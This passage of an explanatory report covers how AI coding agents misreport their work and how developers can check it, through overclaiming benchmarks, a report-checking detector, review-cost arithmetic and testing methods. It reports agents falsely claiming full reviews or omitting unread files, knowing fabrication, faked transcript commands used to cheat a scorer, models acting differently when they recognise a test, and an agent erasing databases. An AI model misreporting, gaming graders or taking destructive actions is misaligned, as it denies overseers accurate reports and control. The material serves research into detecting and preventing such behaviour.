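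Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, although the median activity time was 5.6 minutes. Some of this work would have been necessary even without the false report. In the pull request case, the agent would still have had to upload the work to the right place.

### Claims about unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a narrower kind of claim that is easier to verify. They asked agents to review large collections of files, then checked whether the agents had opened every file. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan based on a software team's backlog.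 Each collection contained 100 to 519 files, and the agent had to write a short brief about it. The researchers kept the collections small enough for the models to take in all the text at once.

The researchers recorded every command the agents ran and its output. For each file, they identified the lines that appeared in no other file. A file counted as opened if at least one of those lines reached the agent, including through a search or a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. Seeing only the filename did not count. This standard is generous, because one line is enough to count a long file as opened. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, the agent received less than half of the distinctive lines.

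An AI judge then compared each agent's final report with the list of opened files. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection to see what the agents missed.

| Outcome | Runs (1,140) | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Admission: left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Omission: left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
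| Overclaim: left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading, meaning they contained an omission or an overclaim. The instructions asked agents to explain how they chose what to review, so an agent that did not mention the unopened files left out information the user wanted.

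All twelve models misled users in more than half of their incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 5 misled users in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, each time by falsely claiming a full review. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention the gap. A measure that counted only explicit false claims would have ranked Grok 4.6 as the most honest of the twelve, even though about three quarters of its reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

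Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Most of the difference came from the files they had not read. When an agent had seen all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. But a reader who is told about a gap can ask for the rest of the review, which a falsely assured reader has no reason to do.

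The rates do not carry over to ordinary coding work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the collections large and spread the clues across several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Unlike most programming tasks, a review can be incomplete without anyone being able to tell from the result. Nobody can see that the agent skipped a file, whereas a missing feature is visible as soon as someone tries to use it. An agent can also do a good review by searching for likely problems without opening every file, which is misleading only if the agent claims or implies that it read more than it did.

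A further experiment suggests that using subagents makes reviews more thorough but does not make agents more honest about the remaining gaps. The researchers ran six models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user would therefore have received a misleading report in about 46% of all runs without subagents and about 31% with them. The main agent may lack information about what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

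### False reports, failed tasks and deception

An agent can accurately report that it failed at a task, or do a task well but misdescribe how it did so. For example, an agent might write a correct web page but claim to have tested it in three browsers when it used only one.

The online shop's agent made the opposite kind of mistake. It misunderstood the task, but its report might have matched the session's records, since the tests passed and the request did not mention coupons.

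Some false claims look like inattention, and neither study assumes that an agent means to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one in the file, although they do not treat this as established. The model's behavior resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" of Manzey's students.

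Other false claims are harder to explain as mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, lists "knowing fabrication" among the problems researchers found by analysing the model's internal activity. Anthropic also describes a session in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found this model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

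The evidence a reviewer needs depends on whether an agent is careless or trying to look successful. A careless agent's records will usually reveal its mistake, but an agent that is trying to look successful may falsify its records as well as its report. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. METR found clear evidence of faked commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. This was an extreme case, in which the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. A transcript is external evidence only if the agent cannot write to it or choose what goes into it.

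### Why agents overclaim

The most common explanation for inaccurate reports is the way models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot tell finished work from unfinished work that is convincingly reported as finished, training rewards both.

Suppose a grader gives a model 0.4 points for honestly reporting partly finished work, 1 point for claiming to have finished, and 0 if it detects that the claim is false (these numbers are invented). If the grader detects false claims with probability *p*, a false claim earns 1 − *p* on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever *p* is below 0.6. A grader that catches half of all false claims would therefore still train the model to make them.

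The best evidence for this explanation is a developer's account of its own model. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims its o3 model made about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which a model learned to predict what software tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make the predictions more accurate. Persuasive wording does not work on every grader, however. In another test they cite, a fixed persuasive answer that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

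A second possible explanation is that models rarely make false reports during training because the tasks are easy enough to finish. Training would then never teach a model the difference between finishing work and reporting it finished, and this difference would matter only on longer or more tedious tasks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. METR found that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks, which fits both explanations equally well. Examining training records could distinguish them, because only the first predicts that many false reports earned high scores. OpenAI's account favours the first explanation for o3. Nobody has tested either explanation for the models in OverclaimBench.

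Graders often give one score to a whole attempt, which may involve hundreds of steps. This could make the problem worse, because training can reinforce a false sentence along with the good work around it. Such scoring does not favour false claims in particular, but it lets them persist.

Some studies have also found that agents trained on short tasks tend to stop early even when they could continue. That could explain why agents leave files unread, but not why they don't tell users. Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem. In the subagent experiment, the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as the weaker ones to mislead users when a review was incomplete.

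### What AI companies publish

AI companies now measure false claims of completion themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 made such claims less often than the company's earlier models in an automated audit, in which AI systems put the model through many test scenarios. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that the audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and tasks that involve several agents. Both kinds of task are common in agentic coding.

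Fable 5, an earlier model, did much better on one test of honest reporting than on another. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic system card by the technology company Digital Applied, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right, because OverclaimBench uses long reviews that an agent might cut short, and a large improvement in code summaries does not guarantee a low rate of false claims on long reviews.

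Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover different kinds of behaviour, so the figure doesn't show whether false reports became rarer.

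Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". By that standard, an agent's report should be equally accurate when nobody is likely to check it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the audit of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An AI judge concluded that the model had recognized a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little indication of how recognizing a test changes the model's behaviour. If this makes the model more careful about what it claims, the audits will underestimate how often it makes false claims in ordinary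 use.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clear reports are easier to check, but they can still be false.

### What a checkable report contains

Guidance for coding agents already asks them to list the commands they ran and the results. Yang and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the false claims they studied often accompanied real commands and real results, from which the agents had concluded too much. They recommend that agents state, for each claim of success, which version of the work it refers to, under what conditions they checked that version, what record supports the claim, and what remains unchecked.

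The shop's agent could have presented its work like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Orders over €50 now ship free | Output of the tests with a €40 and a €60 basket, neither with a coupon | Other kinds of order |
| The existing tests still pass | The test command and its full output: 212 run, 212 passed, none skipped | Anything the tests do not cover |
| The change is in the pull request | The identifier of the latest version in the pull request | Whether it works on the live site |

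The first row would have given the developer a chance to notice the problem even if the agent had never thought about coupons. An agent can list only the gaps it is aware of, but it can always describe the conditions it tested, and a person who knows the shop may then see what is missing.

The evidence for an agent's claim should be the record itself, since the agent's description of the record can contain the same error as the claim. In one of Yang's cases, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and filtered the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean". But the tool can print the "No fixes applied" line even when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. A reader who saw that line next to the claim could have questioned whether "no fixes applied" meant that nothing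 needed fixing.

In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin froze the next time the user tried it. An accurate report would have said that the test succeeded but that the agent had not yet tried the plugin in the real program.

Inaccurate reports matter even more when another agent continues the work. The second agent may have only the first one's notes, and if those notes describe an untested feature as finished, the second agent has no reason to test it. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest listing established results and pending checks separately in such notes.

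They have not tested whether reports of this kind lead people to better decisions. More text does not necessarily help. In Kaufman's experiment with AI-written assertions, explanatory comments did not improve programmers' judgments overall. A report with evidence attached is still a self-report if the agent selected the evidence, so a reviewer may also want to rerun a command independently.

### Attempts to detect and prevent false claims

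Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to check an agent's report before anyone relies on it. The tool divides the report into checkable claims, looks for the kinds of errors the researchers had found in the challenged claims, compares each claim with the session's records, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

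The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |

On macro-F1, a score that combines missed claims and false alarms for both kinds of claim, FaithDetector reached 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%.

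About 21% of all claims in the test were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag. However, the absence of a flag is another success signal that people may trust too much. The tool missed 63 unfaithful claims, and it can only compare a report with the records.

FaithDetector correctly flagged one agent's claim that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. In another case, an agent reported that a standard installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. FaithDetector flagged this claim because nobody had confirmed afterwards that the file existed, but the researchers considered the claim reasonable and counted the flag as a false alarm.

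The result probably makes the tool look somewhat better than it is. The same team defined the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference came from FaithDetector's list of error types and how much from its procedure, which was more structured than the simple request.

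Training models to report accurately would deal with the problem earlier. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, and it reported that this reduced the problem. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and 93.6% of their reports on those runs were misleading.

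This doesn't prove that the training failed, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. The benchmark's tasks were also possible to finish, unlike the ones OpenAI used for training, and a model could learn to admit that it cannot do a task without learning to admit that it stopped halfway. Smyth and colleagues cite other research that found a similar limit, in which standard safety training removed misaligned behaviour in tests that resembled chats but not in tests where the model worked as an agent.

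A detector could also provide feedback during training, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model might learn to evade an imperfect detector instead of reporting more accurately. A model penalized only for false claims can also avoid penalties by claiming almost nothing. The researchers propose testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. The method should give the work the same score each time and give full marks for reporting only to the accurate report.

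## When is it reasonable to check less?

Skipping a review is reasonable when the effort of reviewing would outweigh the harm from the faults it would catch. To judge that, a developer has to estimate how likely a change is to be faulty despite reportedly passing its tests.

### The chance of a fault after a reported pass

Let *p* be the share of changes that are faulty before testing, *s* the strength of the tests (the share of faulty changes they reject), and *r* the chance that the agent reports a failing result as a pass.

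A faulty change can arrive with a reported pass in two ways. The tests may miss the fault, which has probability 1 − *s*, or they may catch it and the agent may report a pass anyway, which has probability *s* × *r*. Faulty changes with a reported pass therefore make up *p*(1 − *s* + *sr*) of all changes. Assume that correct work always passes, so that correct changes with a reported pass make up 1 − *p*. The chance that a change with a reported pass is faulty is then:

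*p*(1 − *s* + *sr*) / [*p*(1 − *s* + *sr*) + (1 − *p*)]

Review is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that a fault remains, *d* is the share of remaining faults that a reviewer finds, *L* is the loss avoided by finding one, and *C* is the cost of the review.

Suppose 20% of changes are faulty, a reviewer finds 60% of the faults that get past the tests, each fault found saves 50 hours of later trouble, and a review takes one hour. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are faulty and 800 are correct.

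| | Tests catch 70%, honest reports | Tests catch 95%, honest reports | Tests catch 95%, 10% of failures reported as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes with a reported pass | 60 | 10 | 29 |
| All changes with a reported pass | 860 | 810 | 829 |
| Chance of a fault | 7.0% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Hours saved per review | 2.1 | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| Decision | Review | Skip | Review |

The break-even chance of a fault is 1 ÷ (0.6 × 50), or 3.3%. Stronger tests bring the chance well below that, but misreporting brings it back to just above. Better tests could not fully make up for the misreporting. If the tests caught every fault but the agent still reported 10% of failures as passes, 20 of 820 reported passes would be faulty, or 2.4%.

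The assumption that correct work always passes is false, but the error often makes little difference. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a program written entirely by AI, found a faulty test in 7.6% of the times the AI wrote code and a fault in the code itself in only 3.8%. If a tenth of the correct changes in the table's second column failed, the chance of a fault after a pass would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

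Very unreliable tests are a bigger problem, because a pass is evidence of correctness only if correct code passes more often than faulty code. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on AI-written tests, derives a condition for this. If a test has a 50% chance of reaching the fault, for example, it must have more than a two-thirds chance of being valid. The derivation pessimistically assumes that an invalid test rejects correct code and passes faulty code.

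### How long to check

How long to check can also depend on how likely a fault is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of revealing a fault that is still there. In its main example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(chance of a fault ÷ 0.85%), where ln is the natural logarithm.

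With Lijo's costs, it would be reasonable to spend about 10.5, 2 and 7 minutes checking the three cases in the table, respectively. Even the change that didn't merit an hour's review is worth a quick look.

The model also implies that, as long as checking is worthwhile, someone who checks for the ideal time lets faults through at the same rate, 0.85%, however good the AI is. Better AI saves this person time, but fewer faults get through only once the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on the assumption about how people search, and Lijo shows that it fails under some other assumptions.

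### Optimal checking as the standard for complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault doesn't prove that the person monitoring a machine was complacent. People who monitor machines usually have several displays to watch and can't look at all of them at once, so they will miss some events even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often a person should have looked, and then show that the person looked less often. Moray later called monitoring at the right level "eutactic" and monitoring too much "sceptical".

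They also objected to the blame the word implies. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their warning that the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied this standard to the flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues had used in 1993. An eye tracker recorded where 24 people looked. The researchers calculated the best strategy from preliminary tests of how performance depended on looking. It was to look every 4.3 seconds at the gauges that showed malfunctions, every 1.5 seconds at the steering display and every 8.5 seconds at the fuel display.

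People whose automation reliably corrected 87.5% of malfunctions looked at the gauges less than the other groups did and less than the model's optimum. But by the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, they were monitoring about as efficiently as the others and moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to reliable automation. These people still looked too little in the early blocks, which fits the definition of complacency. The results are stronger evidence against complacency building up over time than against complacency itself, although each group had only about six people.

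The optimal strategy was almost the same when the automation corrected only 56.25% of malfunctions, whereas the rule for code review justifies less checking when there are fewer faults. The results differ because the two models measure loss differently. Bagheri and Jamieson scored the percentage of uncorrected malfunctions that people missed, so missing two out of two counted as much as missing seven out of seven. The code review rule uses the expected damage, which is smaller when there are fewer faults. Whether someone is complacent can therefore depend on which loss the standard is meant to minimize.

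For the same reason, a drop in reviewing does not by itself show bias. In the second column of the table, a developer who approves all 810 passing changes unread makes the right decision, even though ten faults get through. In the third column, the same choice is slightly wrong, but the project's history would look the same in both cases.

The standard applies only to how much people check. A commission error is still automation bias, even if the check that produced the contrary evidence was not worth making.

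Aerossurance also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist, to replace talk of complacency with asking whether the person underestimated the risk or understood and accepted it. In code review, a developer may think that faults are rarer than they are, or may estimate them correctly but care little about the loss. In the second case, skipping the review can be sensible for the developer but bad for the company, because the developer often does not bear the loss from a missed fault. Asking the developer to be more vigilant would not change that incentive.

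### Where the rule can mislead

Developers rarely know the numbers they need to apply the rule. The studies of agents' reports don't supply *r*, because they counted many kinds of false claim, not just failing tests reported as passes. Developers can estimate *s* with mutation testing, but the estimate may be too high if the agent could revise its code against the same tests.

A run of good experiences is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a developer has thoroughly checked 50 passing changes and found every one correct. At 95% confidence, that rules out only fault rates above 5.8%, which is not enough to justify skipping review when the break-even chance is 3.3%. Lijo estimates the number of clean checks needed by dividing three by the break-even chance, which gives about 90 here. If each check finds only 60% of faults, the number rises to about 150. The count must also restart when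 the agent or the type of work changes much.

Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer is wrong about the fault rate. An AI reviewer could look up each of nine figures in short financial briefs, and its instructions counted a missed error as ten hours lost. When it correctly believed that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it let none through. When Lijo told it that only 3% did, it usually looked nothing up and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. According to the times in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer was a single AI model doing arithmetic with the times it had been given, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

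Overestimating the fault rate usually wastes less time than underestimating it. In Lijo's main example, trusting the AI ten times too much wastes 33.5 minutes per task if faults are common, compared with about seven minutes for trusting it ten times too little.

Teams can measure some of the inputs by planting faults. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in scientific software and ran each faulty version through automated checks and a review by an AI agent. Most of the defects would have reached the project's code without the review. The agent rejected 46 versions, 44 for the planted defect and two for another reason. Only the 44 should count towards *d*, because an unrelated complaint may leave the real fault in place. Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones.

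Teams should measure *d* on faults that have passed the tests, because these are the hardest to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. Using 39% instead of 60% lowers the saving in the table's third column from 1.05 hours to 0.68, which changes the decision from review to skip. Reviewers also tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, so *d* may fall as tests get stronger. A low *d* makes a review less useful but doesn't make the change safer, so changing how people review may be better than skipping review.

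A team that estimates its average loss from a few past faults can miss rare disasters. Suppose 99 of every 100 missed faults lose a team 10 hours each and the other one loses it 4,010 hours. The average is 50 hours, as in the table. But a team that looks back at its last 20 missed faults has an 82% chance of finding no disaster among them, and would then estimate the average at 10 hours. With the weaker tests, the expected saving from a review would appear to be 0.42 hours instead of 2.1, so the team would skip the review.

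Even a correct average can mislead if one loss would ruin the company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* mentions cases in which an agent made by Replit erased databases. A company that cannot recover its customer records can't make up for losing them by saving an hour on each of a thousand other changes. For actions that could cause such a loss, it makes more sense to limit the worst possible outcome than to compare averages.

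### When there is too much to review

Reviewing everything can use up much of the time that AI saves. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a version of it. Lijo calculates that if people spend that long reviewing every output, GPT-5 can make the work at most about 3.6 times faster, even with perfect drafts.

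Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large companies had too few reviewers even before coding agents arrived. Their full test suites can also be too slow to run on every change, so the changes that get the least review time may also get the weakest testing.

If review time is limited, a team can spend it where each hour saves the most. Here are three changes to the online shop, with invented numbers and a reviewer who finds 60% of the remaining faults:

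| Change | Chance of a fault after a pass | Loss per fault | Review time | Hours saved per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 1% | 2,000 hours | 4 hours | 3.0 |
| Delivery charges | 7% | 50 hours | 1 hour | 2.1 |
| Page layout | 10% | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 0.6 |

The layout change is the most likely to be faulty but the least worth reviewing. A reviewer with four free hours should use them to review the card payment change, which leaves no time for the delivery change, even though that would have been worth reviewing too.

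The team can also leave the delivery change out or wait until somebody has time to review it. Either is better than accepting it unread if the change would bring the shop less than the expected loss from skipping the review, which is 7% of 50 hours, or 3.5 hours. The same comparison applies to every change an agent can produce faster than people can review it.

A quick check for one likely problem can also be worthwhile when a full review is not. With the stronger tests and honest reports, a passing change has an expected loss of about 37 minutes. A one-minute check, such as searching the shop's tests for the word "coupon", therefore saves time on average if it would catch more than about 3% of the remaining faults.

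## Which checks do not rely on the agent's report?

A check that does not rely on the agent's report must use evidence that comes from outside the agent's account and would look different if the work were wrong.

A check can meet only one of these requirements. A colleague who reruns the online shop's 212 tests gets evidence that the agent did not produce, but the tests pass whether or not the code handles coupons correctly. Suppose the agent writes that it placed a €55 order with a €10 coupon and paid €4.90 for delivery. That result would rule out the coupon error if true, but the only evidence for it is the agent's statement. A developer who places the same order personally meets both requirements.

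Even official tests can fail to meet the second requirement. Gao experimented further with the Django test that had accepted a faulty repair of the "flush" command. With a correct repair in place, Gao removed the flush command from the test and bypassed the program's normal way of writing text. The test still passed, apparently because Python flushed the output while clearing away an object the program no longer needed. When Gao kept that object alive, the test failed. The most direct way to find such a weakness is to break something on purpose and see whether the check fails, which is the idea behind mutation testing.

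In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "testimony", which is what an agent writes about its own work, from evidence backed by a check that the reviewing side ran. Organizing testimony does not turn it into evidence. They sorted the material from coding sessions into changed code, requirements and possible gaps, without verifying any of it, and gave it to AI reviewers. The reviewers caught more faulty patches but also rejected more correct ones.

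Jarmak recommends using an agent's report only to mark work as ready for checking, never as finished. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

### Rerunning the tests from a clean start

The simplest external check is to run the tests again without the agent:

1. Take the exact version in the pull request and install it on a fresh machine or in a fresh container, following the project's own instructions.
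2. Restore the test files and test settings from before the agent's change, or read every line the agent changed in them.
3. Run the whole suite and save the result of each test.
4. Compare the number of tests that ran, failed and were skipped with the numbers from before the change.

Continuous integration already does much of this, but it usually runs the test files in the submitted version, including any that the agent edited.

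A clean rerun shows that the tests pass on this version. It removes most of the risk that an agent reports a failure as a pass, but it does not make the tests any better at catching bugs. The developer still has to trust the expected results in the tests, the description of the environment and the software that runs the tests. The main drawback is the computer time a rerun takes, which can be considerable in a large project.

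Agents' own test commands are often hard to repeat. Goel and colleagues searched for these commands in the records of 6,724 patches that had passed a benchmark's official tests. For 3,777 patches, they found no test command that could run on its own. They reran the commands for 2,945 others, and 2,495 (85%) passed twice with the same number of tests. The remaining 15% are not evidence that the agents lied or that the code was wrong, since every patch had passed the official tests and an agent may, for example, delete a temporary test when it finishes.

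A rerun can also fail to show whether a repair works. In one of Gao's cases, an agent repairing pytest, a testing tool, accidentally deleted a line that pytest needs to start, so none of the four selected tests ran. After Gao restored the line, three of them passed, but the test of the requested repair failed. A developer should record a run in which no tests start as unknown, rather than as a pass or failure of the repair.

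Software can also misread the output of a test run. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an audit in which correcting the program that read the test logs changed the recorded results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified, before the auditors added any tests.

### Tests the agent has not seen

Someone can write tests from the requirements, store them where the agent has no access, and run them only after the agent has finished. The agent cannot revise its code to fit these tests, so if the code passes, it meets the requirements in cases the agent did not prepare for.

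Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that a hidden test influences an agent's code once the agent learns that the code failed and revises it, even if the agent learns nothing else about the test. The test therefore loses much of its value after the first failure the agent hears about, and the team needs a new one for the next version.

Such tests catch many wrong patches. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), they rejected more than a fifth of the repairs that had passed AI-written tests. They also rejected about a fifth of the patches that had originally passed on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 100 of the patches that their added tests had rejected on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 47 contained faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. The added tests cost $4.98 for each task they improved. However, an AI model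 wrote them with access to the official fix, which a team working on an unsolved problem does not have.

AI-written tests are weaker when there is no fix to work from. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote complete test suites for 165 applications from written specifications alone. On average, 88% of their tests were valid, meaning a correct program passed them. But the best agent's suites caught only 55% of the faults the researchers had planted, and four of the six agents caught less than 40%.

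Withheld tests can also reject correct work, because their author may have had one particular solution in mind. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The withheld test required the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which the task never mentioned, so a repair that returned the original entry would stop the crash and still fail. In a worse case, the withheld test wrongly expected the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

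Aggarwal and Hu estimated how much correct work tests reject when they demand details the task doesn't state. They had two AI models look for such tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. An AI model then loosened only the unstated requirements, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests passed the new ones.

Some of those patches are probably wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that had seemed fair, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the ones they inspected were incomplete repairs. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches in that group. Before a team sends work back because it failed a hidden test, someone should check that the requirements include the behavior being tested.

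### Tests that fail before the change and pass after it

A test that passes on both the old and the new code gives no evidence that the agent added anything. To show that a feature is new, a developer runs a test on the code from before the change, confirms that it fails because the feature is missing, and then runs the same test on the new code. This takes only one extra run.

It does not show that the expected result is right, as the agent's mistaken coupon test demonstrated. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well tests written by AI agents separated correct patches from wrong ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. The official tests determined which patches counted as correct, so any errors in those tests carry over into the results.

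| Agent that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The last column counts tasks where the tests failed on the old code, passed on the official fix, and gave the correct result for all the other patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the first two conditions on 59.29% of tasks, but most of those tests gave the wrong result for at least one other patch.

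One task concerned Caddy, a web server that could not start when its configuration listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It also required an error message that nobody had asked for when the setting was empty. The test rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones.

Requiring every test to fail first also excludes useful tests of behaviour that should stay the same. The shop's original code charged €4.90 for every delivery, so a correct test of a €55 order with a €10 coupon passes on that code. It fails on the agent's new code and is the only test that exposes the error, but a team that kept only tests that fail first would discard it.

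Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, search for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. An AI model reads a proposed change, lists ways it could go wrong, and writes tests to catch those mistakes. Most changes are supposed to alter something, so a failing test may only have detected the intended change. After filtering the candidates, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether the behaviour a test had detected was intended. Eight of the cases were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The figures do not measure how many faults the tests missed.

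### Property-based testing

A property is a rule that a program's output must follow for every valid input. In property-based testing, a person writes the rule. A tool then generates hundreds of inputs and reports any that break the rule, usually after reducing them to a simple example.

At the shop, a coupon should affect delivery exactly as if the basket had been that much smaller. A €55 basket with a €10 coupon should cost as much to deliver as a €45 basket without one. In Python, the rule is:

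```python
delivery_charge(basket, coupon) == delivery_charge(basket - coupon, 0)
```

The agent's function breaks this rule whenever the basket is above €50 and the coupon brings it down to €50 or less. If the tool picks baskets between €20 and €100 and coupons up to €20 at random, this happens in one case out of eight. The chance that none of 100 cases triggers the error is less than two in a million.

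The developer doesn't have to work out what each delivery should cost, so it is easy to try many inputs. But a function can follow the rule and still be wrong. If the agent had set the threshold at €60, or charged everyone €4.90, both sides of the equation would still match. The method depends on someone choosing good rules, and the developer still needs a few ordinary tests with known answers.

Random inputs also tend to miss faults that affect a single value. If the function were wrong only for baskets of exactly €50.00, a test of 100 random baskets worth up to €100 would have about a 1% chance of including such a basket.

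Property testing is most useful when people would otherwise test only typical inputs. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe a task in which Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The official test used only a text password, so 25 patches that did not convert other types to text passed the test. A property test that also generated numbers as passwords would have exposed them.

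### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where they behave differently. A person then decides which differences are faults.

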